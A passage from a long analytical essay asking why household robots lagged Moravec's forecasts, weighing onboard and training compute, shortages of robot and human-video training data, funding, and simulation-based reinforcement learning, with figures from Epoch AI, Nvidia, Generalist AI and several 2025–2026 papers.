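The last two rows count arithmetic operations on graphics processors (GPUs, chips that do many simple calculations at once) as instructions, which overstates the hardware's performance. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, put the $10,000 chip, Nvidia's V100, at about 100 trillion operations a second. Moravec expected in *Mind Children* that a computer at that price would reach a tenth of that speed by 2020 or 2030, so his hardware forecast was good and perhaps slightly cautious.

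A robot also needs a computer it can carry and power, but this requirement caused little delay for the simplest machines. In 2004 Moravec wrote that Seegrid was building vehicles with about 1,000 MIPS on board, and by 2008 its vehicles had 5,000 MIPS.

The gap between the computers that existed and those roboticists could get was much wider at the higher thresholds. In 1998 the fastest experimental supercomputers reached a few million MIPS, but they cost tens of millions of dollars and their owners needed them for physics. Moravec concluded that "AI research must wait for the power to become more affordable." Six years later, Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured over 10 trillion operations a second. That reached Moravec's 1980s estimate for the whole brain, though he noted that such machines were not available for robotics work.

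### What a robot computer's operations are worth

Robots can now carry hardware that exceeds, at least on paper, the 100 trillion operations a second that Moravec wanted for a human-like robot. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a computer module designed to sit inside a robot, went on general sale in August 2025, as Crowe (2025) reported in *NVIDIA Jetson Thor bring 2K teraflops of AI compute to robots*. Its advertised top speed is 2,070 trillion operations a second on 130 watts, about twenty times Moravec's figure.

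That comparison overstates Thor's computing power. In Moravec's unit, one instruction might add two ten-digit numbers, store a result or jump to another part of the program. The operations in Thor's headline figure are arithmetic on four-bit numbers, which can take only sixteen different values. Nvidia also assumes that half the weights in a neural network (the adjustable numbers that training sets, also called parameters) are zero, and counts the operations the chip skips as a result. Without the skipped operations, Thor can perform 1,035 trillion operations a second with four-bit numbers and 517 trillion with eight-bit numbers, according to the specifications in Maheshwari (2025), *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI*.

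The two units have no fixed conversion rate. Detecting edges in an image means doing the same simple arithmetic at a million points, which suits a GPU well, whereas a program that keeps choosing between branches would leave most of the chip idle. Even neural networks run slower on Thor than its rating suggests. Nvidia rates Thor at 7.5 times the compute of its predecessor, Orin, but in the company's own tests Thor ran language and vision models only 1.3 to 4.9 times as fast. It ran GR00T N1.5, Nvidia's model for humanoid robots, 2.7 times as fast.

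Memory is a more serious limit. Moravec observed in 1998 that useful computers have had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS throughout computing history, and he thought brains fit the same ratio. He therefore expected a human-like robot to need 100 million megabytes. Thor has the speed he expected such a robot to need, but its 128 gigabytes of memory is nearly 800 times too small. By his ratio, that much memory suits a machine of 128,000 MIPS, roughly the level he assigned to a mouse. He did allow that fast controllers, such as those in high-performance aircraft, manage with much less memory for their speed, but a robot that has to remember a house and know how to cook probably can't.

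Moravec's 100 trillion may also be the wrong target. In a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts and compared four ways of estimating the brain's computing power. He relied most on estimating the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to perform the brain's tasks. He gave less weight to scaling up from the retina, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain. He considered 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second a plausible range and thought 10^15 would more likely than not be enough. He put the chance that the brain's abilities require more than 10^21 at under 10 percent.

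Moravec's 10^14 lies in the lower half of Carlsmith's range. Thor just reaches 10^15 with four-bit numbers, but the top of the range is a hundred times higher. Carlsmith also assumed that a machine has all the memory and data transfer it needs, and warned against using his figures to judge particular computers. Some later estimates are lower. In *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, Steven Byrnes called 10^14 a very conservative upper bound, about what one gaming GPU can do. A reader objected that he had overlooked basic differences in how such chips run neural circuits. On the low estimates, there has been enough computing power to run a robot at human level since about 2020. On Carlsmith's central estimate, there has been enough since 2025, and on the high ones there still isn't.

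### Two hundred commands a second

A robot's computer also has to deliver each answer in time. A language model can take several seconds to produce a reply, but a robot hand closing on a glass needs new commands many times a second. Larger models contain more information about objects and instructions, but they are slower because the chip must work through all their parameters for every answer.

Thor's memory limits both the speed and the size of the models it can run. Thor can read 273 gigabytes a second from memory. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills 7 gigabytes. Reading it through once takes about 26 milliseconds, so the model can give at most about 39 answers a second. Storing the parameters in four bits each doubles the rate but usually makes the model less accurate. The largest general-purpose models would not fit in the memory.

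Figure's *Helix* (2025) describes a common way around the problem, dividing the work between two networks. The larger one has 7 billion parameters and starts from a model trained on internet images and text. Seven to nine times a second, it processes the scene and the spoken or written instruction and condenses what matters into a list of numbers. A network with only 80 million parameters reads the latest list, along with fresh camera images and joint positions, and sends out commands 200 times a second, or about 25 for each update from the large network. Each network runs on its own GPU on board the robot. Figure trained the two together and included the delay between them in the training, so that the small network learned to work with slightly outdated lists.

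In 2026 Figure added a third network for balance and contact, described in *Introducing Helix 02*. It has 10 million parameters and runs 1,000 times a second. Multiplying each network's size by its rate gives 56 billion parameters a second for the largest, 16 billion for the middle one and 10 billion for the smallest. This ignores how much input each one handles, but it shows that Figure roughly traded size for speed at each level.

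Another remedy is to have the model produce a sequence of movements each time it runs. *FreshVLA* (2026), for example, plans twelve steps ahead. The robot can then move smoothly between outputs, but it reacts late if the object slips in the meantime. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* pairs a model that reasons about the scene with one that controls movement, and Google also offers a lighter version of the control model that runs on the robot itself.

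These workarounds show that the computing power needed to run a robot's program still constrains its design, but not that it accounts for the failures. A laboratory robot bolted to a table can use computers in the next room. *LAP* (2026) describes a robot model with 3 billion parameters that controlled real arms in real time on a single gaming GPU. McCarthy's 1976 objection also applies here, since most household objects keep still. A robot with the right program and a slow computer should be able to tie up a bag of rubbish, even if it takes an hour, but no robot had shown this by early 2026. Faster chips would not fix the existing programs, though they would let developers use bigger ones, which might work better but would still need training.

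### One percent of the frontier

Training a model can take far more computation than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that takes about 10^10 FLOP to label one picture but took about 10^19 FLOP, a billion times more, to train. Cheap chips inside robots are therefore weak evidence that anyone had enough compute to train good policies.

The largest robot models were trained with about a hundredth as much compute as the largest AI models of any kind, according to the main comparison of the two, which Epoch AI published in August 2025. Epoch AI collected robot models from public lists, expert suggestions and its own database, and kept those that had been tested on a real manipulation task. It could estimate training compute for 26 of them. It fitted one trend to the 14 that ranked among the five largest when released and another to the largest AI models of any kind,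 then compared the two trends as of 6 August 2025.

The hundredfold gap could be from about 20-fold to 400-fold, because Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for the robot trend runs from about 6 × 10^23 to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. From 2018, the robot trend grew about 4.5-fold a year and the frontier trend about 5-fold. At those rates, a hundredfold gap amounts to only about three years of growth. In August 2025, the robot trend was at the level the frontier trend had reached in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released GPT-3.5.

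However, most of that compute went into training that did not involve robots. Epoch AI counts all the training behind any parameters that affect a robot's actions. For Google's RT-2, this includes training the vision-language model it was built on and the image and text models used to build that model. The extreme case is PaLM-SayCan, from 2022, in which a language model that had never trained on robot movements helped decide what the robot should do. Its training used 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, more than any robot model of 2025 in the data. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, which tidied homes it had never seen, used about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly a fortieth as much. Total compute by this definition is therefore a poor guide to how well a robot can handle objects.

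Robot-specific training is more relevant, and the gap there is much larger. Epoch AI examined ten of the models and found that GR00T N1.5 used the most compute for this training, about 10^23 FLOP. That is a third of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020 and about 1/2,000 of the frontier trend for August 2025.

The comparison also omits compute that developers spent on simulations or on generating training data, which can be considerable. Nvidia used an estimated 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train the largest of its Cosmos models, a family that produced training data for an earlier version of GR00T. Epoch AI also excluded models whose compute it could not estimate to within a factor of about thirty, including Google's Gemini Robotics. Google built that model on Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose model, so including it under Epoch AI's counting rule might have narrowed the gap considerably. It would have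 changed the figure for robot-specific training much less.

In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that final training runs used less than half of the research compute at each of three AI companies, including the Chinese firms MiniMax and Z.ai. In robotics, *LAP* reports that each finished model took about 50 hours to train on a group of 64 Google AI chips, while the project's roughly 200 large runs, including those for rival methods, took over 4,000 hours in total.

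No comparable estimate exists for the models of 2026. Generalist AI, an American start-up, has probably scaled up training the furthest. It trained GEN-1, released in April, with more compute than its predecessor. *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports that by August the next model had been training continuously for over eight months. Neither announcement gives a total in FLOP. Robot-specific training has very likely passed 10^23 FLOP by now, but nobody outside these companies can say by how much.

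### Could robots have used more?

Epoch AI concluded that compute was not the obstacle. Many of the strongest robot models come from laboratories such as Google DeepMind that also train far larger models. These laboratories had the chips but evidently saw no way to use more of them on robots. Epoch AI suspects that the main reason is a shortage of robot data, though it is also possible that robot hardware is the limit. If Epoch AI is right, the unused compute is an "overhang," and robots could improve quickly once data or hardware stops holding them back.

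A defender of the hardware claim can answer that nobody has tested it, because robots never received as much compute as language did. Even a laboratory that owns the chips gives up revenue for every one it moves to robotics if it can sell access to a chatbot instead. The owners of supercomputers in 1998 similarly preferred to use them for physics. The laboratory's choice shows that robots looked like a worse investment, but more compute could still improve them.

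The best evidence for the defender comes from experiments that vary the amount of training. In *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (2025), Generalist AI reports training models of different sizes on a very large collection of recorded manipulation. A model with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving, while models with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. The company suggested that physical skill has a higher compute threshold than language, which would fit Moravec's paradox. Before anyone had that much data, researchers using small models could easily have missed the effect.

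*RoboJEPA* (2026) found a similar pattern in world models, networks that predict what a robot's cameras will see after a movement. It compared training on short and long sequences, using models of up to 8 billion parameters. Short sequences gave better predictions at low compute, and long ones gave better predictions at high compute. A laboratory with a small compute budget would therefore have picked the method that does worse at high compute. This matches the discovery reading of the hardware claim, which predicts that some good ideas look bad until compute is cheap. However, both studies measured prediction error, not whether robots could finish chores.

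The same GEN-0 announcement contains the best evidence for Epoch AI's view. Generalist AI's computers could process 6.85 years of recorded experience in a day, so one pass through its entire collection of 270,000 hours would take four and a half days. New recordings arrived at 10,000 hours a week, about one-fortieth of the rate at which the computers could process them. Generalist AI nevertheless declared that robotics was no longer limited by data. Xiaomi (2026), which makes a competing robot model, disagreed eight months later and blamed scarce data "more than anything else" for how little such models had grown.

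According to the investment firm Activant Capital, average success on a set of dexterous tasks rose from 64 percent with Generalist AI's GEN-0 model to 99 percent with GEN-1. The company had increased compute and data and changed its training methods at the same time, so any of the three could have caused the improvement.

Small models may also have been a sensible choice. The blogger ameliakmichael points out that robot developers mainly use vision-language models to parse commands and identify objects, and that small ones already do this well enough. The need to react quickly also favors small models. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, a small piece of text, image or movement. To use even one percent of the training compute on the 2025 frontier trend, a 7-billion-parameter model would need about 50 trillion tokens. Part of the gap in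 training compute therefore follows from the need to react quickly, and would remain even if training chips were free.

Epoch AI's inference is right for the best-funded laboratories of 2025. With the data and model sizes they had, they would have gained little from a hundred times more compute. This doesn't show that compute was never a constraint, because a laboratory that obtained a hundred times more recordings would need larger models and longer training runs to benefit from them.

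### Money and staff

Robotics may have lagged because it had too little money and too few people. It was plainly short of both when Moravec made his forecasts. In 1999 only a few dozen small research groups were working on robots that could guide themselves through unfamiliar places. Even if the hardware for a lizard-like robot was cheap by 2005, few people were trying to write its software.

University groups still work on tiny budgets. *Lost in Reconstruction* (2026), a study of how robot models represent movements, used about 1,500 GPU-hours on a shared cluster, including failed runs, which would cost a few thousand dollars at most to rent commercially. *FreshVLA* used one computer with eight GPUs to train its models. Groups with budgets this small cannot test whether a robot model improves with a thousand times more compute.

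Venture capitalists put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robot start-ups in the first eleven months of 2026, more than twice the record set in all of 2025, according to Dealroom data in Lichtenberg (2026), *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year*. The total omits what companies such as Google, Amazon and Tesla spend on their own robots. The start-ups have to pay for motors, factories and staff as well as chips.

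Money did not limit robot-specific training to 10^23 FLOP in 2025. A data-centre GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need about 70,000 hours for a run of that size. At two to three dollars an hour, the run would cost roughly $140,000 to $210,000, less than the salary of one good engineer. A run at the frontier trend of August 2025 would have cost about 2,000 times as much, or $300 million to $460 million. Few robot start-ups could have paid that, but companies with hundreds of millions of dollars still spent far less on training runs than they could have.

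Slow progress was also partly to blame for the shortage of money. Customers had returned robots that got stuck, and investors stayed away until robots with learned policies began to fold laundry. The shortage therefore explains some of the delay before the early 2020s, especially because it kept the number of people working on the problem small. It explains much less about 2025 and 2026, when robotics had funding but household robots still failed at most chores.

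### How much compute does a chore need?

By Moravec's figures, the computing power to run the small-brained robots he forecast for 2010 was available about five years early, and the computing power for the mouse-like robots he forecast for 2020 was available at least five years early. Human-level hardware is much more recent, but he did not expect human-like robots until 2040.

But those figures may have been far too low for housework. A neural network does about two operations per parameter for each token of input, and a camera image usually makes a few hundred tokens. At eight images a second, the larger network in Helix would therefore do tens of trillions of operations a second. This is thousands of times the speed of Moravec's lizard, and closer to his figure for a human than to the one for a monkey. Yet robots of this kind are only beginning to manage the chores he assigned to the lizard.

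Current networks may waste most of that calculation, and programmers may one day fit the same skills into a much smaller computer. But if housework does need tens of trillions of operations a second, affordable hardware for it arrived between the late 2010s and 2025, and robots are a few years late rather than twenty. This interpretation of the record is the most favourable to the hardware claim, but it also makes the claim much less useful, because a forecaster in 1999 would have needed to know how much compute the finished software would use.

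## Is the main obstacle a shortage of training data?

Epoch AI suspected that robotics laboratories in 2025 left computing power unused because they had too little robot data to train on. Many roboticists share that view. They compare robots with language models, which learned from text that people had put online for other reasons, whereas people had not been posting records of how to move a robot's arm.

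### What one example contains

Imitation learning trains a robot on recordings of a task. The training program gives a neural network the camera images and joint positions from one moment in a recording, and the network predicts the robot's next movement. The program then compares that prediction with the movement the robot made and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the difference. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) explains that language models train in much the same way. A program cuts a passage of text at some point and has the model predict what comes next.

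Teleoperation was long one of the most common ways to make robot recordings. A person uses controls to steer a robot through a task such as folding a towel, while a computer stores the video and the position of every motor. The Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg calls this a variant of puppeteering in which a computer can record the puppet's joints exactly. Each trial yields a few minutes of data.

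Such recordings suit the robot because it made the movements itself. But each hour of data takes an hour of a robot's time and an hour of a person's. The operator often can't feel what the gripper is touching, so delicate movements come out clumsy. According to Potter, only a fraction of what operators record is useful for training.

Text was different because it already existed. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, and Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people had written about a thousand times as much good, accessible text. No comparable stock of robot recordings had built up. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) attributes this to a vicious circle in which people buy robots only if they are useful, but making them useful takes data that only robots in use can supply. Cars avoided this problem because people drove them even without autonomy, which produced driving data.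 Moravec had expected a robot industry to collect the data in the course of business, but hardly any industry existed for household robots.

### A hundred thousand years against one

Goldberg (2025) estimated in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data used to train a large vision-language model. The largest teleoperated robot dataset reported at the time held about one year of recordings, which many people and robots had made in somewhat less than a year. At that pace, he wrote, a general-purpose robot with as much data as ChatGPT would arrive in 100,000 years.

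The figure of 100,000 years is about right. Someone who read 250 words a minute without sleeping would get through roughly 175 million tokens a year, so 17.5 trillion tokens would take 100,000 years. Today's largest models train on tens of trillions. The figure of one year depends more on what you count. Goldberg's own company, Ambi Robotics, had already collected 22 years of data, though only from machines that sort parcels.

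His figure of 100,000 years assumes that data collection never speeds up. The 100,000-fold gap would close in about 17 years if the largest dataset doubled every year, and in five if it grew tenfold every year.

Companies have collected data much faster since he wrote, mostly by recording people instead of robots. Generalist AI gives people low-cost wearable devices that record what their hands do, and trained the base versions of GEN-0 and GEN-1 on those recordings alone. Dyna Robotics (2026) used more than a million hours of video filmed from the wearer's point of view, which it equates to about 170 years of waking experience. Maniformer, a subsidiary of the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, says it has also collected more than a million hours of data without robots, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck*. *Genie Envisioner* (2025) gives the size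 of AgiBot's large public dataset of robot recordings, and *HumanScale* (2026) mentions a model trained on 20,000 hours of such recordings.

The table converts hours to years of 8,760 hours, so that a recording running day and night for a year counts as one.

| Dataset | Made with | Hours | Years | Still short of 100,000 years by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot World Beta (2025) | robots | about 3,000 | 0.3 | 290,000-fold |
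| Xiaomi's home recordings (July 2026) | robots | 7,200 | 0.8 | 120,000-fold |
| Training data of the model LingBot-VA (by June 2026) | robots | 20,000 | 2.3 | 44,000-fold |
| Xiaomi's main dataset (July 2026) | devices without robots | 100,000 | 11 | 8,800-fold |
| Generalist AI, GEN-0 (November 2025) | wearable devices | 270,000 | 31 | 3,200-fold |
| Generalist AI, GEN-1 (April 2026) | wearable devices | 500,000 | 57 | 1,800-fold |
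| Dyna Robotics, DYNA-2 (August 2026) | human video | 1,000,000 | 114 | 900-fold |

Goldberg specified that robot data must combine video with a robot's motor commands. By that definition, the gap has hardly narrowed. If recordings of people also count, it shrank more than a hundredfold in a year, and another ten yearly doublings would close it. Figure's Index may be growing faster than anything in the table. If it adds 35 minutes of experience every second, as reported in September, it gains about 2,100 years of recordings every year and would reach 100,000 years in less than half a century at that rate. How serious the shortage is therefore depends on whether a robot can learn from watching people.

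### What robots learn from human video

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative public test in *Open-HumanWAM*. They started with 104,000 hours of first-person video, each frame labelled with wrist positions and how far the hand was open. They kept the 50,000 hours in which the hands were visible, busy and steadily tracked. About four fifths of those hours came from the internet, and software had estimated the hand positions in them. They trained networks on amounts ranging from 100 to 50,000 hours to predict the next stretch of video and the next movement, treating each hand as a two-fingered gripper.

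Each network then trained on 50 robot examples for each of 50 tabletop tasks in a simulator, always against the same plain background. In that setting, the stronger of two designs succeeded 87 to 89 percent of the time with or without human video. But human video made a large difference when the surroundings changed.

| Human video used | Success with new backgrounds | Success with new backgrounds, clutter, lighting and table height |
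|---|---|---|
| none | 29.2% | 7.7% |
| 100 hours | 49.1% | 21.5% |
| 5,000 hours | 62.4% | 32.2% |
| 50,000 hours | 73.2% | 42.9% |

So video of people does count as training data. When Ma and colleagues compared equal amounts of human video and robot recordings using the weaker design, human video gave better results from 500 hours upwards. With new backgrounds, a thousand hours of human video scored 48.2 percent, compared with 45.6 percent for 5,000 hours of robot recordings. They also tested real robots on four tasks, including folding a towel and tidying a desk. With an unfamiliar tablecloth or lighting, the robot succeeded in 27 of 40 attempts if its network had trained on human video and in one of 40 if it had not.

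The gains come slowly, though. Ma and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in hours of human video added a constant number of percentage points to the success rate, about 8 in the hardest setting. At that rate, going from 43 to 90 percent would take nearly a million times more video, or about five million years of it. That extrapolation is too long to take literally, but it suggests that adding more hours of video is, on its own, a poor way to make robots reliable.

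Changing the training method required far fewer resources than collecting more data. Adding wrist cameras, an extra training stage to adapt the network to them, and a longer final round on the robot examples raised success in the hardest setting to 68.9 percent with the same 50,000 hours of video. By the formula, achieving that improvement through data alone would take more than a thousandfold increase. Another model, which also trained on robot recordings and took a picture of the desired result as part of its instructions, reached 84.6 percent.

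### Other scaling experiments

Researchers call a regular relation of this kind a scaling law. The idea comes from language models, and *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (2024) applied it to robots when even the largest datasets held about a year of recordings. No one could follow the curve over a long range until late 2025.

Generalist AI reported the first such curve in November 2025. It trained models on different portions of its 270,000 hours, gave each the same further training on sixteen groups of tasks, and measured how far the predicted movements were from the recorded ones. The error, L, followed the power law L(D) = (D_c/D)^α, where D is the number of recorded movement sequences and D_c and α are constants fitted for each group of tasks. Every doubling of the data therefore cuts the error by the same percentage. *HumanScale* found a similar decline between 100 and 5,000 hours of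 human video.

Prediction error is easy to measure, but a robot can predict movements slightly better and still fail at the task. In April, Generalist AI provided better evidence by reporting success rates. On its test tasks, robots succeeded 19 percent of the time on average with no earlier training on human recordings and 64 percent of the time with GEN-0's training on them. The two models were otherwise similar, whereas GEN-1's rise to 99 percent had several possible causes. Figure found a similar improvement in unfamiliar homes when it compared Helix 2.5 with and without Index.

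Two other groups measured success rates as they added training data. In *GE-Act 2.0* (2026), a robot's success rate rose from 17 percent to 23, 27 and finally 44 percent as the training data grew from 300 to 30,000 hours. Nineteen of the twenty groups of skills improved. The exception was opening and closing zips, which the models never managed in 240 trials on two kinds of robot. The larger datasets also came with more compute, which may explain some of the gain.

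Dyna Robotics covered the widest range, from 1,000 hours of human video to a million. topicqueue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* reports that Dyna's average score on fourteen tasks rose from 20 percent to 28, 45 and then 53 with each tenfold increase in video, or about 11 points per step. If the trend continued, Goldberg's 100,000 years of data would bring the score to about 85 percent. But averages can hide sudden jumps on single tasks. Dyna's score for turning a key in a lockbox stayed at zero through 100,000 hours and then reached 90 percent at a million, so a developer who had stopped at 100,000 hours would have concluded that the task could not be learned from video.

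Broader training data can also reduce the data needed for each new task. Xiaomi compared its model with Physical Intelligence's π0.5, the model that learned to tidy from recordings in about 104 homes, on four new tasks that included packing phones and loading laundry. With under ten hours of examples per task, Xiaomi's model succeeded 75 percent of the time and π0.5 40 percent. Giving π0.5 up to four times as many examples raised its success rate only to 53 percent. The models differ in more than their data, and Xiaomi ran the test itself, so the result shows at most that broad training data can help more than extra examples of one task.

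### Which hours?

Robots learn more from an hour of varied tasks than from an hour of repeating one task. Ma and colleagues tested this by building two series of datasets from a single source. The smallest set in one series had 100 hours covering 62 tasks, while the smallest in the other had 100 hours covering 2,288 tasks. Both series grew to the same 5,000 hours. Based on the fitted lines, the more varied 100 hours gave a success rate about eight percentage points higher with new backgrounds, roughly the gain from tripling the hours.

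Generalist AI likewise says that the quality and diversity of data matter more than volume. Its published figures don't establish this, because they compare eight datasets from different suppliers without varying the volume, and prediction errors differ by less than 5 percent across the datasets.

Labels for hand movements can also add a great deal, although video can help without them. When Ma and colleagues had the network predict only video, not hand movements, it succeeded 13 percent of the time with new backgrounds. Adding hand movements for half of the footage raised that to 35 percent. *Ego4WAM* (2026) reports a gain on a simulated test from 15,000 hours of video without any movement labels.

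YouTube is the largest untapped source of training data. Goldberg noted that it holds about 35,000 years of video but thought that nobody would be able to recover precise finger movements from it in the foreseeable future. He may still be right about precision. But the 40,000 hours of internet video in Open-HumanWAM were labelled only with estimated wrist positions, and a robot trained partly on such rough labels did much better than one trained without them. Most YouTube video is less suitable than this because it shows neither hands at work nor the view from the worker's head.

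Bad recordings can be useful too, if they are labeled as bad. A network that copies careful and careless attempts alike tends to average them. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Physical Intelligence, describes a way to avoid this. People graded recordings from 1 to 5 and marked the mistakes, and the network received those labels during training, along with how long each attempt took. In use, the robot is told to work fast, at top quality and without mistakes. This method let the company train on failed attempts that it would otherwise have thrown away. *LDA-1B* (2026), which used another method, reports a 10 percent gain from training on low-quality recordings of the kind developers usually discard.

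π0.7 also shows more transfer than its predecessors. It folded a T-shirt on a type of robot that had no laundry in its training data, about as well as expert operators did when they first tried it by remote control. With a person coaching it step by step, it put a sweet potato into an air fryer, an appliance it had not been taught to use. Ai and colleagues list taking out a trash bag among the jobs it does reliably without special training. If that includes lifting the bag from the bin, it is more than any robot had shown in February.

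Chinese robot makers complain more about the quality of training data than about the quantity. Several told Yicai Global that the recordings on sale vary in quality, and one chief executive said that purpose-built collection sites lack the complexity of real factories and shops. Some companies now collect their own data.

The strongest evidence that more hours of video are not enough comes from *What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach* (2026). Dong, Bagchi and colleagues trained networks to predict what a person would see next, given how the person's hands were about to move, and scored the hands and the handled objects separately. As training grew from 300 to 30,000 hours, the predicted hands came close to the real ones, but the predicted objects remained much less accurate. In one example, the hands are almost exactly right, but the paper they are folding has the wrong shape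 throughout.

Most of the progress on hands didn't require the extra data either. When Dong and colleagues drew a stick figure of the arms and fingers into the network's input, training on 1,000 hours gave better hands than 30,000 hours had without it. Scores for objects still levelled off at a low value. Of the remedies they tried, only giving errors in moving objects more weight during training raised that value. Compute had grown along with the data in this experiment, so increasing both did not solve the problem.

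These networks predict video and do not control robots, and a robot can work with poor predictions if it checks the scene again every second or so. Still, much of knowing how to fold paper is knowing what happens to it when you fold it.

### How much does a robot need?

Robots may need less data than the language models of 2025, which Goldberg used as his standard. GPT-3 could already attempt many language tasks from a few examples, and its 300 billion training tokens would take about 1,700 years to read at the speed used above, a sixtieth of Goldberg's figure. Dyna's million hours are a fifteenth of GPT-3's total. An hour of video is not equivalent to an hour of reading, so the gap could easily be much larger or smaller.

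Generalist AI compares its own model, GEN-1.5, to GPT-3. After a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, the model succeeded in 59 percent of attempts at ten short tasks, such as opening a zip or taking money out of a wallet. After five minutes of examples per task, it succeeded in 83 percent. These tasks are much simpler than cleaning a kitchen, but the results suggest that a useful degree of generality can appear with far less than 100,000 years of data.

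Yao Maoqing, who runs Maniformer, thinks robots may need about 100 million hours of data to follow open-ended instructions and succeed at common tasks 70 to 80 percent of the time, as 董 reports in *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年！*. That is 11,400 years, about a ninth of Goldberg's figure and a hundred times what the largest datasets hold now. The estimate is an informed guess, since the report gives no derivation, and Yao has a commercial interest in it because he sells data.

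People need much less data. A twenty-year-old has been awake for about 117,000 hours, less than half the length of GEN-0's training data, and can learn to fold a fitted sheet in an afternoon. DYNA-2 was trained on more hours of experience than any person has ever had. If hours mattered most, it should be better at manual tasks than anyone in history.

One reply is that people do not start from nothing. Moravec's explanation for why dexterity is hard was that it evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and a child may inherit the results. Another reply is that a child chooses what to try next and feels what happens, while the network learns only from recordings. Both replies imply that the amount of data a robot needs depends on how it learns. With a better learning method, today's recordings might be enough. The shortage is therefore due as much to current learning methods as to the supply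 of recordings.

The low scores on broad tests also suggest that a shortage of data is not the only obstacle. On RoboDojo, a simulated set of 42 tasks, the model that Ma and colleagues trained on 50,000 hours succeeded 14 percent of the time. They attribute much of the shortfall to the model's simple design, which gives it no way to remember what it saw earlier. Training it on more video would not have fixed this. On the tasks that test memory, it scored 6 percent, against 47 percent for a rival model called DM0.5.

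### Chips first, recordings second

A defender of the hardware claim can accept all the evidence for a data shortage and still argue that limited computing power caused it. Recording people costs money, and nobody pays for recordings that no computer can use. On this view, companies started collecting data once there was enough computing power to make it worthwhile.

Some evidence suggests that limited computing power contributed to the shortage of data. GEN-0's smallest version soon stopped improving, so a laboratory limited to small models would have seen little point in more recordings. Compute is also needed to turn raw video into training data. Xiaomi used a vision-language model to describe its 100,000 hours of video because people could not have labelled that much by hand. A language model also captioned most of the video in Open-HumanWAM. Footage of people cooking and folding laundry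 was on the internet for years before computers could extract anything from it that a robot could use.

The dates fit less well with the idea that adequate compute is enough to set off data collection. If it were, the rush to collect data in late 2025 should have come several years earlier. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about three times as much compute as had gone, by August 2025, into robot-specific training for any model Epoch AI examined. Head-mounted cameras were also already cheap in 2020. Yet the largest robot dataset in 2025 held only about a year of recordings, and the laboratories with the most chips used most of them for other work.

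Using extra compute to train repeatedly on the same recordings could not have filled the gap in the meantime. In early runs, Ma and colleagues noticed that networks trained on small datasets soon stopped improving, and that further training could even make them worse in unfamiliar surroundings. Robot developers had to wait for recordings after the chips were available, whereas language developers already had their text.

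Part of the delay probably arose because companies didn't know that recordings of people could be used to train robots. As late as August 2025, Goldberg wrote that robot data had to include a robot's own movements, which would mean that every hour of data needed a robot and an operator. Once companies found that the cheaper recordings of people worked, they gathered a hundred times as much data within about a year. They needed a good deal of compute to find this out, which supports the discovery reading of the hardware claim. But the finding came years after the compute was available, which counts against the prompt reading.

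The data still missing could be bought. If a person wearing a camera costs $10 an hour, Yao's 100 million hours would cost $1 billion and Goldberg's 100,000 years nearly $9 billion. Both sums are less than investors put into humanoid start-ups in the first eleven months of 2026. But most of the cost is wages, which do not fall when chips get cheaper.

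## Can computing power replace real-world data through simulation?

Practice in simulation gets cheaper as chips do, unlike recordings of people. If a robot can learn a skill in simulation and then use it in a real kitchen, more computing power gives it more experience, and the hardware claim should hold for robots much as it did for chess. Moravec expected his third generation of robots to learn this way.

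Training in simulation has worked far better for legs and drones than for hands. This comparison is close to a natural experiment on the hardware claim, because the best-known projects all used the same reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, and computers of roughly the same era.

### Four thousand robots on one graphics card

A physics simulator calculates how a robot and the things around it will move over the next few milliseconds, given the forces on them, then repeats the calculation from the new positions. Reinforcement learning adds a policy to train and a score to train it with. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a four-legged robot called ANYmal.

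The simulation ran 4,096 copies of the robot at once on a single GPU. Fifty times per simulated second, a neural network received each copy's speed, its joint positions and the height of the ground at 108 points around it, and set a target for every joint. Each copy gained points for matching its commanded speed and direction, and lost points for jerky movements, high motor forces and knocks to its knees or shins. About every half a simulated second, the algorithm adjusted the network to make movements with better results than expected more likely, and all the copies continued with the new version. Training took 1,500 such rounds.

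The simulated copies of the robot started on easy terrain. A copy that walked past the edge of its patch moved to a harder one, where each step of a staircase might be 20 centimetres high instead of 5. A copy that covered less than half the required distance moved back to an easier patch.

A policy trained in simulation has to work on a real robot, which the simulator only approximates. Stanford's course notes *Sim2Real Robot Learning* describe the problem with two functions. In simulation, the next state is f_sim(x, u, e), where x is the current state, u is the motor command, and e stands for numbers, such as masses, that someone has to supply. In reality, the next state is f_real(x, u). The mismatch between the two functions causes the simulation-to-reality gap, which is the loss of performance when the policy runs on a real robot.

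The usual remedy is to vary e at random during training, which roboticists call domain randomisation. Rudin and colleagues gave each copy its own ground friction, from 0.5 to 1.25, added errors to the sensor readings and shoved every copy every ten seconds. A policy that copes with all of this will probably cope with the real values too, as long as they lie within the range. Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) describe a further technique for walking robots. Developers first train a "teacher" policy that receives information only a simulator has, such as the exact friction underfoot, and then train a "student" to imitate the teacher using only the readings a real robot would get.

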